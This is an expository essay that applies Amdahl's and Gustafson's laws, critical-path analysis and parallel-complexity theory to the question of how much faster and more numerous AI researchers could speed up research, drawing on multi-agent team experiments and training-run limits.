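# Serial bottlenecks and Amdahl's law as limits on the value of AI speed and copies

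## What Amdahl's law says, and how speed differs from copies

Amdahl's law is a formula from computer engineering that gives the most anyone can gain on a whole job by speeding up one part of it. Engineers first used the idea to judge whether computers with many processors were worth building, and people now apply it to AI systems that do research. Unlike a human researcher, such a system can run as many copies at once, and faster hardware can make each copy think faster. A thousand fast copies of a good researcher would do more than a thousand times the research on some kinds of work, but on others they would finish less than five times as fast as one ordinary researcher, because much of the job consists of steps that have to wait for something else.

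### The 1967 argument and the formula

The idea goes back to Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM. For a decade, others had predicted that the future lay in joining many processors together, and Amdahl argued against them. His argument rested on what he called housekeeping, the instructions a computer spends on managing data rather than on the calculation itself. Housekeeping had taken up about 40% of the instructions in production runs for some ten years, and it looked sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might cut housekeeping by half, but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. That alone would limit the gain to five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel processing was wasted unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. But he did not think the bottlenecks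 were permanent, since engineers had got past each earlier one, even if nobody could foresee how.

His paper contains no equations, but the formula that now bears his name takes only a little arithmetic. Let the whole job take 1 unit of time. Suppose a better tool makes a share f of it s times faster and leaves the rest alone. The improved part now takes f/s and the rest still takes 1 − f. Speedup means the old time divided by the new time, so

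speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If workers can share 90% of a job (f = 0.9), ten workers finish it in 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, a speedup of 5.3. A thousand workers finish it in 0.1009 of the original time, a speedup of 9.9. No number of workers can push the speedup past 10, because the remaining tenth of the job still takes a tenth of the original time. The maximum speedup is 1/(1 − f), which drops quickly as f falls. For a program that is 80% parallel, *Refocusing Amdahl's Law* (Teodorescu, 2020) gives a speedup of 3.57 on ten processor cores and a maximum of 5.

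*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) derives a general version of Amdahl's law in which a program can have any number of parts, each with its own speedup. Dividing each part's share of the original time by that part's speedup and adding the results gives the new running time as a fraction of the original. The overall speedup is 1 over that fraction.

### Gustafson's reply

The law contributed to a good deal of scepticism about machines with very many processors. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), Gustafson described three programs that he and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had run on a machine with 1,024 processors. A beam-stress calculation reached a speedup of 1,021, a wave simulation 1,020 and a fluid-flow simulation 1,016. Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of only 91 on such a machine for a job that is 1% serial. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) recounts that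 newspapers ran stories suggesting that someone had disproved a basic law of computing.

Gustafson explained that, outside academic research, hardly anyone buys a thousand processors to run the same small problem. Engineers with a bigger machine choose a finer grid or more time steps and let the run take about as long as before. The parallel part of the job grows with the machine, while loading the program and reading the input take the same time as before. If a share s′ of the running time on N processors is serial, one processor would take s′ + (1 − s′)N times as long to do the same enlarged job, and that ratio is the speedup. With s′ = 0.008 and N = 1,024, it comes to 1,016.

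*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that the two formulas measure the serial share on different machines and agree once that difference is taken into account. Gustafson's 0.8% is a share of the running time on the parallel machine, while Amdahl's formula uses the share on a single processor. If the parallel run takes one unit of time, the enlarged job would take about 1,016 units on a single processor. The serial part would still take 0.008 units, or about eight millionths of the total. With that share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of about 1,016.

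Amdahl's form fits when the job is fixed, such as finding out whether a particular drug is safe or why a particular server failed, and the question is how soon it will be done. Gustafson's form fits when the time is fixed and the question is how much gets done in it. Sachs (2017), in *Zebras Hate You For No Reason*, gives an everyday example in which someone whose internet line becomes ten times faster will probably download sharper pictures and wait about as long as before.

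Gustafson's form also requires the extra work to be worth having, which is not guaranteed in research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that a factory with twice the inputs can at least make the same goods twice. But two research teams that do the same work still have only one discovery between them. The processors at Sandia could each take a different piece of one large calculation, but a thousand copies of one researcher need a thousand different useful things to do and a way to combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology" and argues that at any moment it sets a finite limit on how many researchers a field can use.

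### The critical path

Real jobs rarely fall neatly into a serial part and a parallel part. One step may need the results of two others and hold up three more. The usual approach is to draw the steps as a network and find the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must come in order. The time that chain takes is the shortest time the job can take, even with unlimited workers.

Teodorescu's example has 18 steps of one second each, so one worker needs 18 seconds. The longest chain of dependent steps has six steps, so no number of workers can finish in under six seconds, and the speedup cannot exceed 3. A careless use of Amdahl's formula gives a ceiling of 9, because it counts only the first and last steps, 2/18 of the work, as serial and treats the 16 steps in between as freely divisible, even though some of them depend on one another. The same mistake is easy to make about a research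 project, where many people are busy at once but the finishing date still depends on one line of work.

### Waiting, dependent thinking and divisible thinking

Amdahl was comparing two ways of adding power to a computer, using more processors or using a faster one. Anyone who employs AI researchers has a similar choice between running more copies and running each copy faster. More copies shorten only the work that can be done in parallel. Thinking speed, meaning how fast one instance works through sequential steps of thought, shortens both that work and reasoning that has to be done in order. Neither more copies nor faster thinking makes a cell culture grow faster.

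To keep the effects apart, split a job by its original time into three shares that add up to 1. The waiting share, w, goes on events that no thinker can hurry. Dependent thinking, c, is reasoning in which each step needs the result of the one before. Divisible thinking, d, is reasoning that many workers can share out at once. With N copies, each thinking k times as fast as the original researcher, the job takes

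time = w + c/k + d/(kN)

This is the general version of Amdahl's law with three parts, whose speedups are 1, k and kN. Suppose, for illustration, that w = 0.2, c = 0.3 and d = 0.5.

| Workforce | Waiting | Dependent thinking | Divisible thinking | Total time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher at human speed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 2.0 |
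| One instance at 30 times the speed | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.2267 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 copies at 30 times the speed | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 0.2100 | 4.8 |

A thousand copies speed up this job less than one instance that thinks 30 times faster. The limit on speedup from copies alone is 1/(w + c) = 2, and ten copies already reach 1.8. The limit from faster thinking is higher, at 1/w = 5. The last row has 30,000 times as much thinking per hour as the first, but its speedup is only 4.8. Waiting takes up 95% of the job's time in that row, compared with a fifth in the original job.

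If there are a thousand separate jobs of this kind, a thousand fast copies can each take one and finish it 4.4 times as fast as an ordinary researcher. Together they do about 4,400 times as much work as one ordinary researcher would in the same time. The waits are as long as before, but they overlap. This is Gustafson's case, and it requires a thousand jobs worth doing and a thousand incubators, or whatever else the waiting requires.

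The formula overstates the benefit of copies in one respect, because it leaves out the overhead of having them work together. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one but deliver about 1.8 times the performance, because they would interfere with each other.

### A faster model without more copies

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a service that runs the model GPT‑5.6 Sol up to 14 times faster than the standard service, at up to 750 tokens (fragments of words) a second. It uses chips from Cerebras, which says the weights and reasoning settings are the same and only the hardware differs (Cerebras, 2026).

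Whole tasks sped up by less than the model's maximum of 14 times. The fast version finished a set of professional tasks, such as legal briefs and financial models, 5.6 times sooner. It finished hard exam questions, where the model's own thinking takes up most of the time, 6.9 times sooner. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) reports that both versions did the professional tasks inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, at the same level of reasoning effort. With s = 14, Amdahl's formula implies that the model's own output took about 88% of the original time on the professional tasks and about 92% on the exam questions. Even an infinitely fast model would then finish the professional tasks only about nine times sooner. Since 14 is a maximum, the true share and the true ceiling may be somewhat higher.

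Adding more ordinary chips would not have done this. Cerebras explains that extra graphics processors let a provider produce more answers at once, but chips that share the work on a single answer must synchronise after every layer of the model. Past some point, adding chips makes that answer slower. A developer can therefore buy copies more easily than speed.

### Where the time goes

AI agents, which are models that work in a loop with tools such as a program that runs code, already spend part of their time waiting for those tools. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that running tools took 54–73% of the clock time for every model in its tests. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports nearly the reverse, with the model's own work taking 71–98% of the run time. These results can both be right, because the split varies between applications. In *From LLM Inference to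 Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten applications and found that tools and their surroundings took the largest share of the time, or tied for it, in five. They also found that the slowest part changed with the request, the model or the hardware. A few long calls can account for most of the time spent on tools. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected coding sessions from 43 developers and found that only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but those made up 85% of tool time.

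In software these waits are minutes or hours, and better tools may shorten them. An experiment that has to run in real time, such as one on a living animal, is harder to shorten.

Dependent steps set a different limit. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared two ways of using roughly the same amount of computation on a long task that a small model had to carry out step by step. The model either reasoned at length before each answer or gave many quick answers in parallel, from which the most common was chosen. Voting helped a little, but far less than reasoning did. The paper notes that parallel voting competes well on mathematics and common-sense questions, so how much copies can substitute for a longer chain of thought depends on the task.

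The formula assumes that every copy has the equipment it needs, so shared hardware complicates it. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies about a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times faster. That is 900 times the thinking, which would give a speedup of 4.7 in the illustrative job above. The interviews pointed to experiment compute, the computing power a developer spends on testing ideas, as a likely bottleneck. When copies have to wait for the same chips, w grows with N. How far clever use of abundant thinking can make up for scarce chips is disputed, and *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* puts the gain from a large, fast workforce at around 20 times. Trammell adds that more chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening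 each experiment requires faster chips or some other technical advance.

Human judgment can also be a serial bottleneck. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models AI-assisted work as a series of decisions, some of which the AI system cannot settle because it cannot predict what the person wants. Those decisions correspond to the serial share in Amdahl's law. In this model, a better system lowers the human effort per decision, but doubling the size of the task still doubles the effort. Someone also has to keep checking the work, because a system that is 99% reliable at each step completes 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. Liang acknowledges that the proportionality between task size and effort follows almost directly from the assumptions, and that a system able to learn during a task could break it. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) describes the resulting bottleneck in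 chip design, where an agent can generate more variants than engineers can inspect, and the number of accepted changes may fall as the number of proposals rises.

A company in a hurry can eliminate the wait for human judgment by no longer requiring a person's approval, but a cell culture takes time to grow whatever anyone decides.

The shares w, c and d describe how people do a job now. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed split between serial and parallel work among the law's assumptions, but engineers keep finding ways to change that split. For example, a coding agent normally has to see the result of one action before it can choose the next. *TomasuLLM* (2026) guesses the agent's next actions, runs them early in isolated copies of the workspace, and uses a result only if the agent does ask for that action. When the guesses are right, some of the serial work can be done in parallel.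 An estimate of w or c is therefore good evidence about the next year or two, but much weaker evidence about a laboratory that has had time to reorganise around fast AI.

### What this means for enhanced humans

Some people hope that enhanced humans, whose intelligence has been raised by biological or other methods, could keep pace with AI. Nobody can copy such people or speed them up at will, so in thinking that can be divided up, they would fall behind by whatever factor the chips allow. They have a better chance where slow steps limit AI's advantage. In the illustrative job, the thousand fast copies do 30,000 times as much thinking as one ordinary person but finish only 4.8 times as fast. If waiting made up 80% of the job, they could finish at most 1.25 times as fast. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* concedes that an excellent choice of experiments can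 partly make up for slow ones. A person who needs three experiments where others need six has halved the waiting, which no number of copies could do by working faster. But a cleverer AI system could choose better too, so this helps only while human judgment is still about as good. AI's lead also widens again wherever the work consists of thousands of separate jobs. Enhanced humans would therefore keep more of their standing in oversight (judging what AI systems do and deciding whether they may go on) than in research if oversight involves more waiting, more thinking in which each step depends on the last, and fewer separate pieces.

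## Teams of AI agents working on one task

The formula in the previous section assumes that copies never interfere with one another. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested this by timing teams of one to five copies of the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2) on three small programming jobs. Each job consisted of twenty Python functions, each with a written specification and tests. The jobs were to build a mathematics library, analyse sales data and draw vector graphics.

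The jobs came in three versions that differed in how many functions depended on one another. In the parallel version, two functions formed a chain, the second depending on the first, and the other eighteen were independent. The mixed version had a chain of ten functions and the serial version a chain of sixteen. The third column below shows the limits that Amdahl's formula gives if the chain is counted as the serial share.

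| Version | Functions in the chain | Amdahl's limit for five agents | Limit if the chain and the rest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 2 of 20 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 of 20 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Serial | 16 of 20 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

The third column sets the limit on speedup slightly too low, because Amdahl's formula assumes that the other agents are idle while the serial part runs. In these jobs, one agent could work through the chain while the others wrote the independent functions. If every function takes equally long, five agents could finish the parallel version in four steps instead of twenty, which is why the last column is higher.

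In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the functions in advance and gave the whole chain of dependent functions to one agent. As predicted, teams gained more speed on the parallel version of the job than on the serial version. The typical speedup on the parallel version was 2.19 across team sizes, significantly below Amdahl's limits, which range from 1.82 for two agents to 3.57 for five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini accounted for most of the shortfall, while the Claude teams did not fall measurably below the limit. On the serial version, teams averaged a speedup of 1.13, close to the maximum the job allows, but used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent.

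In the second experiment the agents had to divide the work themselves. The median speedup across all versions fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical self-organised team took longer than one agent working alone. Even 0.88 is probably too high, because some self-organised teams failed to finish within the allowed number of rounds, and the researchers repeated those runs and left out any that still failed.

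### Where the missing speed went

Agents spent some of their effort undoing each other's work. They edited the same file at the same time, replaced files that a teammate had already finished, or started on a function before the ones it relied on existed. Self-organised teams had a median of 19 failed tests along the way, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round, and one planned to round to three decimal places while another planned to round to two.

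Communication tends to increase as a team grows. Five agents form ten pairs that might need to exchange messages, and a hundred agents form 4,950. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that larger teams sent more messages and had more rounds in which an agent used tokens but finished nothing. In one mixed job, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and many of these offered help or congratulated a teammate. One blocked Claude agent posted the same notice in thirteen consecutive rounds.

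Assigning the work in advance removed most of these conflicts, but it left teams waiting for their slowest member. The slowest agent in a round typically finished 2.64 seconds behind the average when assignments were fixed, and 1.42 seconds behind when a free agent could pick up unfinished work.

A small change to the formula shows how such costs can make a larger team slower. Suppose a tenth of a job is dependent thinking, the rest is divisible, and every agent after the first adds 2% of the original time in coordination. The job then takes

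time = 0.1 + 0.9/N + 0.02(N − 1)

Seven agents give the best speedup, about 2.9. A team of 45 takes as long as one agent, whereas the speedup under plain Amdahl's law would be 8.3. The 2% is an invented figure, but any cost that keeps rising with each added agent eventually makes larger teams slower.

### Equal budgets on divisible and sequential tasks

Teams can be measured by accuracy as well as speed. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues compared how many tasks single agents and teams completed correctly with the same total computation budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark.

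Teams did best on financial analysis, where one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. Success rose from 35% for a single agent to 63% for a team with a coordinator, a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, a test of planning in Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts it. A team had one agent look up the recipe and a second check an inventory that all the agents could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

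Under the equal budget, each team member had only a fraction of the single agent's tokens and spent some of those on messages. A developer with plenty of chips would normally give each added copy a full budget, so its losses on PlanCraft would be smaller. It could still expect little benefit on such a task, because almost none of the work can be divided. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that holds for newer models, teams will increasingly help only on the hardest tasks.

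### More agents on a fixed research problem

Teams do better on longer research tasks. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran one to eight agents, each with its own graphics processor, on 30 machine-learning competitions for up to 72 hours. The scores below are average positions on the human leaderboards, where 100 is the top.

| Agents | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
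| One | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Four, sharing results | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight, sharing results | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight, sharing nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Eight agents that shared their work did better in three hours than one agent did in 24, so their speedup was more than eightfold. Amdahl's law rules out a speedup greater than the number of agents only when the steps are fixed, and the teams did not follow the same steps as the lone agent. A lone agent tends to stick with one approach, while eight can try several and continue from the best.

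The researchers fitted a formula to the results for N agents after t hours:

score = 100g/(g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

With logarithms to base 10, the formula implies that one agent would need about 36 hours to match the score that eight reach in three hours. The score levels off towards 100 as g grows, so each doubling of the team adds fewer points than the one before. After three hours, the formula gives gains of about 7, 6 and 5 points for the three doublings from one agent to eight. In the measured scores, the difference between four and eight agents is too small to distinguish from chance after the first day. Eight agents that shared nothing finished with about the same score as one agent but reached it much sooner.

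*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test on speeding up NanoGPT training. In the study, agents tried to improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes on one chip. Four agents that worked separately and shared $20 got the same average result as one agent with $20 to itself. The four may well have finished sooner, since the study gave both arrangements the same budget but not the same amount of time. On the study's other three tasks, four agents did better than one for the same money, by 21% on a programming contest.

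How agents divide up the ideas seems to matter more than how many agents there are. On a similar training task, *AutoScientists* (2026) had agents form separate teams for the model's architecture, its training schedule and its optimiser. Their first improvement was a change that a single agent had not proposed in 100 attempts. Adding agents can also speed up physical experiments if equipment is added with them. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent had its own robot to test ideas on, and adding more agents and robots sharply reduced the time needed to find a good way of training the robots.

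### Why a second copy adds less than a second researcher

Copies of a model have the same training, so they tend to fail on the same problems. Running the model again may give a different result by chance, but the model's habits stay the same. Tan and colleagues saw one such habit when they asked agents to reduce the number of processor cycles a small program needed. In all three single-agent runs, the agent spent between 58% and 70% of its money on turns that produced no new version, nearly always because it declared that no further progress was possible. One agent called 1,710 cycles the practical limit, but a team whose members periodically discarded their history got the program down to 1,077.

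The effect on a group's judgment has a simple form. Suppose each copy's error has one part that all copies share, from their training, and another part that varies from run to run. Let ρ be the shared part's fraction of the variance. Averaging the answers of N copies shrinks only the part that varies, so the group is as accurate as

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

fully independent judges of the same quality. This is Amdahl's formula again, with the shared error in place of the serial share. If ρ is 0.3, ten copies are worth 2.7 independent judges, and no number of copies is worth more than 3.3. Two copies with ρ = 0.5 are worth 1.3 judges, while two researchers whose errors overlap by only 0.1 are worth 1.8.

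None of these experiments measured ρ, but different models can roughly stand in for different researchers. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) gave eleven optimisation tasks to teams built from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every single-model team scored zero on at least one task, but the mixed team never did. On one mathematical problem, GPT-4o gave the identical answer in every run, so a second copy added nothing. That answer was the best any of the three models found, so agreement among copies is not itself a sign of error.

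The measured benefit of mixing models is fragile, however. In a follow-up on three tasks, it almost vanished when Ann and colleagues left out that one problem. Adding a different model also helps more than adding another copy only if the different model is nearly as capable. Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams under a coordinator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made entirely of the stronger model.

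If a checker can recognise a good answer, a group of agents needs only one success, not a good average. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the expected best of N independent attempts as the average score plus a multiple of the spread between attempts. If scores follow a bell curve, the multiple is about 1.5 for ten attempts, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. If the model's typical attempt is far from a solution, even a thousand attempts may not be enough.

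### Copies need no onboarding

One argument for copies is that AI teams avoid a delay that human teams face when they add members. Mieczkowski and colleagues quote Frederick Brooks's rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that newcomers must learn the project from colleagues who would otherwise be working on it. A new copy can start with the same files, notes and conversation history as the old one, and it already works in the same way.

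*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence for this reply. Its identical agents had no manager and no assigned roles, only a shared folder for results and failures. On a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, five communicating agents solved as many games as 33 independent agents would have. They solved one game in 65% of trials, while all 64 solo attempts at it failed. All the complete solutions came from four of the 25 games, so the exact ratio may not carry over to other work. The same arrangement did help on a 96-hour research task, where four agents compressed a program for recognising handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human solution and 3,160 for the best independent agent.

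Coordination initially put these teams behind independent agents, and the teams caught up only in runs longer than about 400,000 output tokens per agent.

A drawback of easy sharing is that agents tend to become more alike. Wang and colleagues gave teams of up to 100 agents twelve hours on each task, with a common forum for their findings. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a peer's best solution within ten minutes. Such copying helps a small team but draws a large one towards a single approach. On all four tasks where they tried very large teams, a team of 100 scored worse than a team of 64, and ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. They ran only one to five teams of each large size, and the biggest teams had a less complete view of the forum, so the decline is less certain than the advantage of separate teams.

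On three tasks, teams with a manager agent that assigned all the work did worse than independent agents, because the workers waited for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through it. Specialised roles without such a bottleneck look more promising. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports that agents that shared their experience produced faster graphics-processor code when they also had different research roles. The code was faster in all seven comparisons, by between 1.3% and 33.9%.

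These results suggest that how much of a job can be divided among agents depends partly on how people organise them, which fits Trammell's idea that ways of dividing research can improve. But some thinking still depends on the results of earlier thinking, and there may be no way to speed up some calculations by splitting them into parallel parts.

### What assigned and short jobs leave out

In the coding experiment, people had already done the hardest part of dividing the work by splitting each job into twenty functions, listing the dependencies and writing the tests. A research team usually discovers the dependencies as it goes, and deciding how to split the problem is itself serial work that can take longer than any of the pieces. The team may not notice a bad split until the pieces fail to fit together. The measured speedups therefore probably overstate how much faster the same agents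 would be on a job that nobody had prepared.

On the other hand, short jobs can understate the value of teams. When a function takes seconds to write, an agent has little time to make up for the overhead of a message, while a team that works for days can build tools and habits that it reuses later. In the puzzle-game and 96-hour results, teams made up for some of this overhead, but even those jobs were brief compared with a research programme that lasts months and changes its goals along the way.

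Nearly all the long tasks also had an automatic scorer, so an agent could tell immediately whether another agent's idea was worth copying. When Park and colleagues tested agents on a set of computer tasks whose feedback could not reliably rank unfinished solutions, two agents that communicated did no better than two that didn't.

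## Reasoning chains and training runs whose steps must be taken in order

A team of agents cannot finish a job before the longest chain of dependent steps is done, however well they divide the work. In the formula from the first section, c represents this chain as the share of thinking that is dependent. How short the chain can be is partly a mathematical question, because some jobs that look like one long chain have a short parallel solution, while others seem to have none. Training a model is also a chain, since each step starts from the result of the previous one.

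### Work and depth

Computer scientists describe a computation by its work, which is the total number of operations, and its depth, which is the number of operations on its critical path.

Parallel workers can speed up following a chain of pointers, even though it looks about as serial as a job can be. Suppose 1,024 boxes each hold the number of another box, and you want to know where you end up after 1,024 moves from the first. A single worker following the chain can't make the second move until they know where the first one led. But if every box has its own worker, then in each round every worker can look inside the box that their own box points to and copy the number there into their own. After one round each box holds the destination two moves away, after two rounds four moves away, and after ten rounds 1,024 moves away. The depth, meaning the number of steps that must be taken in order,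 drops from 1,024 to 10, but the work rises from 1,024 look-ups to 10,240. The 1,024 workers therefore finish only about 100 times sooner than one worker would. *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026) relies on the same kind of doubling.

Doubling works here because there are only 1,024 places, so the workers can prepare for all of them. They cannot do this for a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at once by a fixed rule. Under Rule 110, a cell becomes 0 if it and its two neighbours are all the same or if only its left neighbour is 1, and otherwise becomes 1. Doubling would require a table showing what every possible row turns into, and a row of 100 cells has about 10³⁰ possible states.

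Extra workers still speed up the automaton. A thousand rows of a thousand cells take a million updates, and a thousand workers can update each row in one step. But they need a thousand steps, and nobody knows a general way to avoid most of them.

### A conjecture that is still open

The class P contains the problems that one processor can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NC contains the problems that have fast parallel solutions. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026) defines these as solutions in which the number of processors may grow as a power of the input's size, but the time may grow only as a power of the logarithm of that size. For a million items, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and its square about 400, so an NC method might take hundreds of rounds where a serial method takes millions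 of steps.

P-complete problems are the problems in P that look hardest to parallelise. Any problem in P can be translated into any P-complete one with little computation, so a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would give one for every problem in P. The standard example is computing the output of a given circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each gate is trivial to evaluate, but only after the gates that feed it have been evaluated.

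Most theorists believe that P-complete problems lack fast parallel methods, or equivalently that NC and P are different, but nobody had proved it as of early December 2026. Such beliefs now deserve slightly less confidence than they used to. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow certain searches must be. The same post covers their proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. But the theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating traditional classes such as NC and P. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he adds that he expects no proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime, by a person or a machine.

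### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, July 2025) brought these ideas to machine learning. It claims that for many important problems, adding parallel computation is not enough and progress requires more sequential steps. It compares a stack of easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that takes the same total computation. Extra processors speed up the stack because many blanks can be filled independently, but in the hard puzzle each blank depends on the others.

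"The Serial Scaling Hypothesis" calls a problem inherently serial if it lies outside a class equivalent to NC, and offers four candidates: cellular automata such as Rule 110, the motion of many colliding bodies, sequential decisions, and mathematical questions. Colliding bodies are a candidate because billiard balls can be arranged so that their collisions imitate any computer. A general shortcut for predicting the balls' motion would therefore be a shortcut for any computation.

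The mathematical example looks weaker to me than the physical one would to a physicist, so it deserves a closer look.

Liu and colleagues note that a school word problem is a network of small calculations, much like a circuit of gates, but such problems have only a handful of steps. Fortnow also explains in his post on VP ≠ VNP that any reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can be rearranged to have a depth of about (log n)², as long as the degree of the resulting polynomial stays moderate. Long chains of plain arithmetic therefore often need fewer sequential steps than they appear to. The better argument for seriality in mathematics is that a solver has to find the right approach, and each idea may depend on what the last one revealed.

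Liu and colleagues state other limits to their argument. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, so a parallel method may handle most cases in practice, or give a close enough answer. For problems believed to lie beyond P, such as many searches through huge numbers of possibilities, the total amount of computation matters more than its order.

The hypothesis also explains why models benefit from reasoning at length. A transformer, the design behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, no matter how hard the question is. When it writes out its reasoning, each token becomes input for the next pass, so a 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens goes through 60,000 layers in sequence. Liu and colleagues prove that diffusion models, which refine a whole answer over many rounds, gain no comparable depth from extra rounds if each round uses a network of fixed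 depth.

Such theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) calculates that a related bound would begin to apply to a small Qwen model at an input length of about 10 to the power 10³⁴, while its tests used 100 to 1,000 tokens. Written reasoning still helped on P-complete tasks, so the theory helps explain why it works but doesn't prove that a particular model must fail without it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) argues that if a model can do only limited serial work between one token and the next, long reasoning has to pass through text that human overseers can read.

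### One long chain or many attempts

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a fixed budget is better used for one long chain or many separate attempts. Aggarwal and Welleck, as cited by Liu and colleagues, found that longer reasoning beat majority voting at the same number of tokens on four mathematics benchmarks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found the same on its step-by-step task. A deeper network can also outperform a larger one. On a simulated humanoid robot, a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units, which has on the order of a hundred times as many connections.

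*UniT* (2026) reports that a model revising its picture step by step needed four images to match the best of ten independent ones. The serial method therefore uses less compute, but the parallel method is faster for someone with enough chips, who can make all ten images at once in roughly the time of one, while the four revisions have to be made in order.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, had models answer competition questions several times, either independently or with earlier answers in view. The independent answers were better in both mathematics and programming. Models that could see an earlier answer thought less and often repeated it, sometimes word for word. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that this is common, and that no earlier work had shown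 off-the-shelf models producing better answers in sequence than in parallel.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Gu and colleagues tested repeated answering rather than one longer train of thought, and they matched the two methods by number of answers, not by tokens. Which method works better depends on how long the necessary chain is. Suppose the budget is 40,000 tokens. If a solution takes 8,000 tokens, four attempts of 10,000 tokens, each with an independent 30% chance, produce at least one success 76% of the time. If the solution takes 30,000 tokens, all four attempts run out before the end, and only a single 40,000-token attempt has a chance.

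Repeated attempts also help less because copies of a model tend to fail on the same questions. In the programming test, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 62.2% of questions right on a single try and 77.8% when Gu and colleagues used the grading tests to pick the best of eight tries. If each try had an independent 62.2% chance of success on every question, eight tries would have solved more than 99.9% of them. Instead, all eight tries failed on 37 of the 167 questions.

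Very large teams of agents can still achieve a lot on problems that reward wide search. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI used 10,000 agents, and its researchers carried key ideas from one team to another. That is up to a century of agent time in under four days. The total time doesn't show how much of the work had to be done in order, but the need to carry ideas between teams suggests that some of it did.

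### The training run as a chain

In each step of a training run, the model processes a batch of examples, and the software works out how to adjust the model's weights and then adjusts them. The next step needs the new weights, so it cannot start early. Thousands of chips can share one batch, and a larger batch gives a more accurate adjustment, so the run needs fewer steps. Once the adjustment is accurate, though, more examples add little. A simple model of this is

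steps = S × (1 + B*/B)

where B is the batch size, S is the smallest number of steps that could ever suffice, and B* is the batch size at which the run needs twice that many.

| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of S | Examples processed, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 B* | 11 | 1.1 |
| B* | 2 | 2 |
| 10 B* | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 B* | 1.01 | 101 |

If chips increase in line with the batch and each step takes the same time, the speedup again follows Amdahl's law. Starting from the first row, ten times the chips make the run 5.5 times faster and a hundred times make it 10 times faster, but no number of chips makes it more than 11 times faster. In the last row, nearly all the extra computation is wasted.

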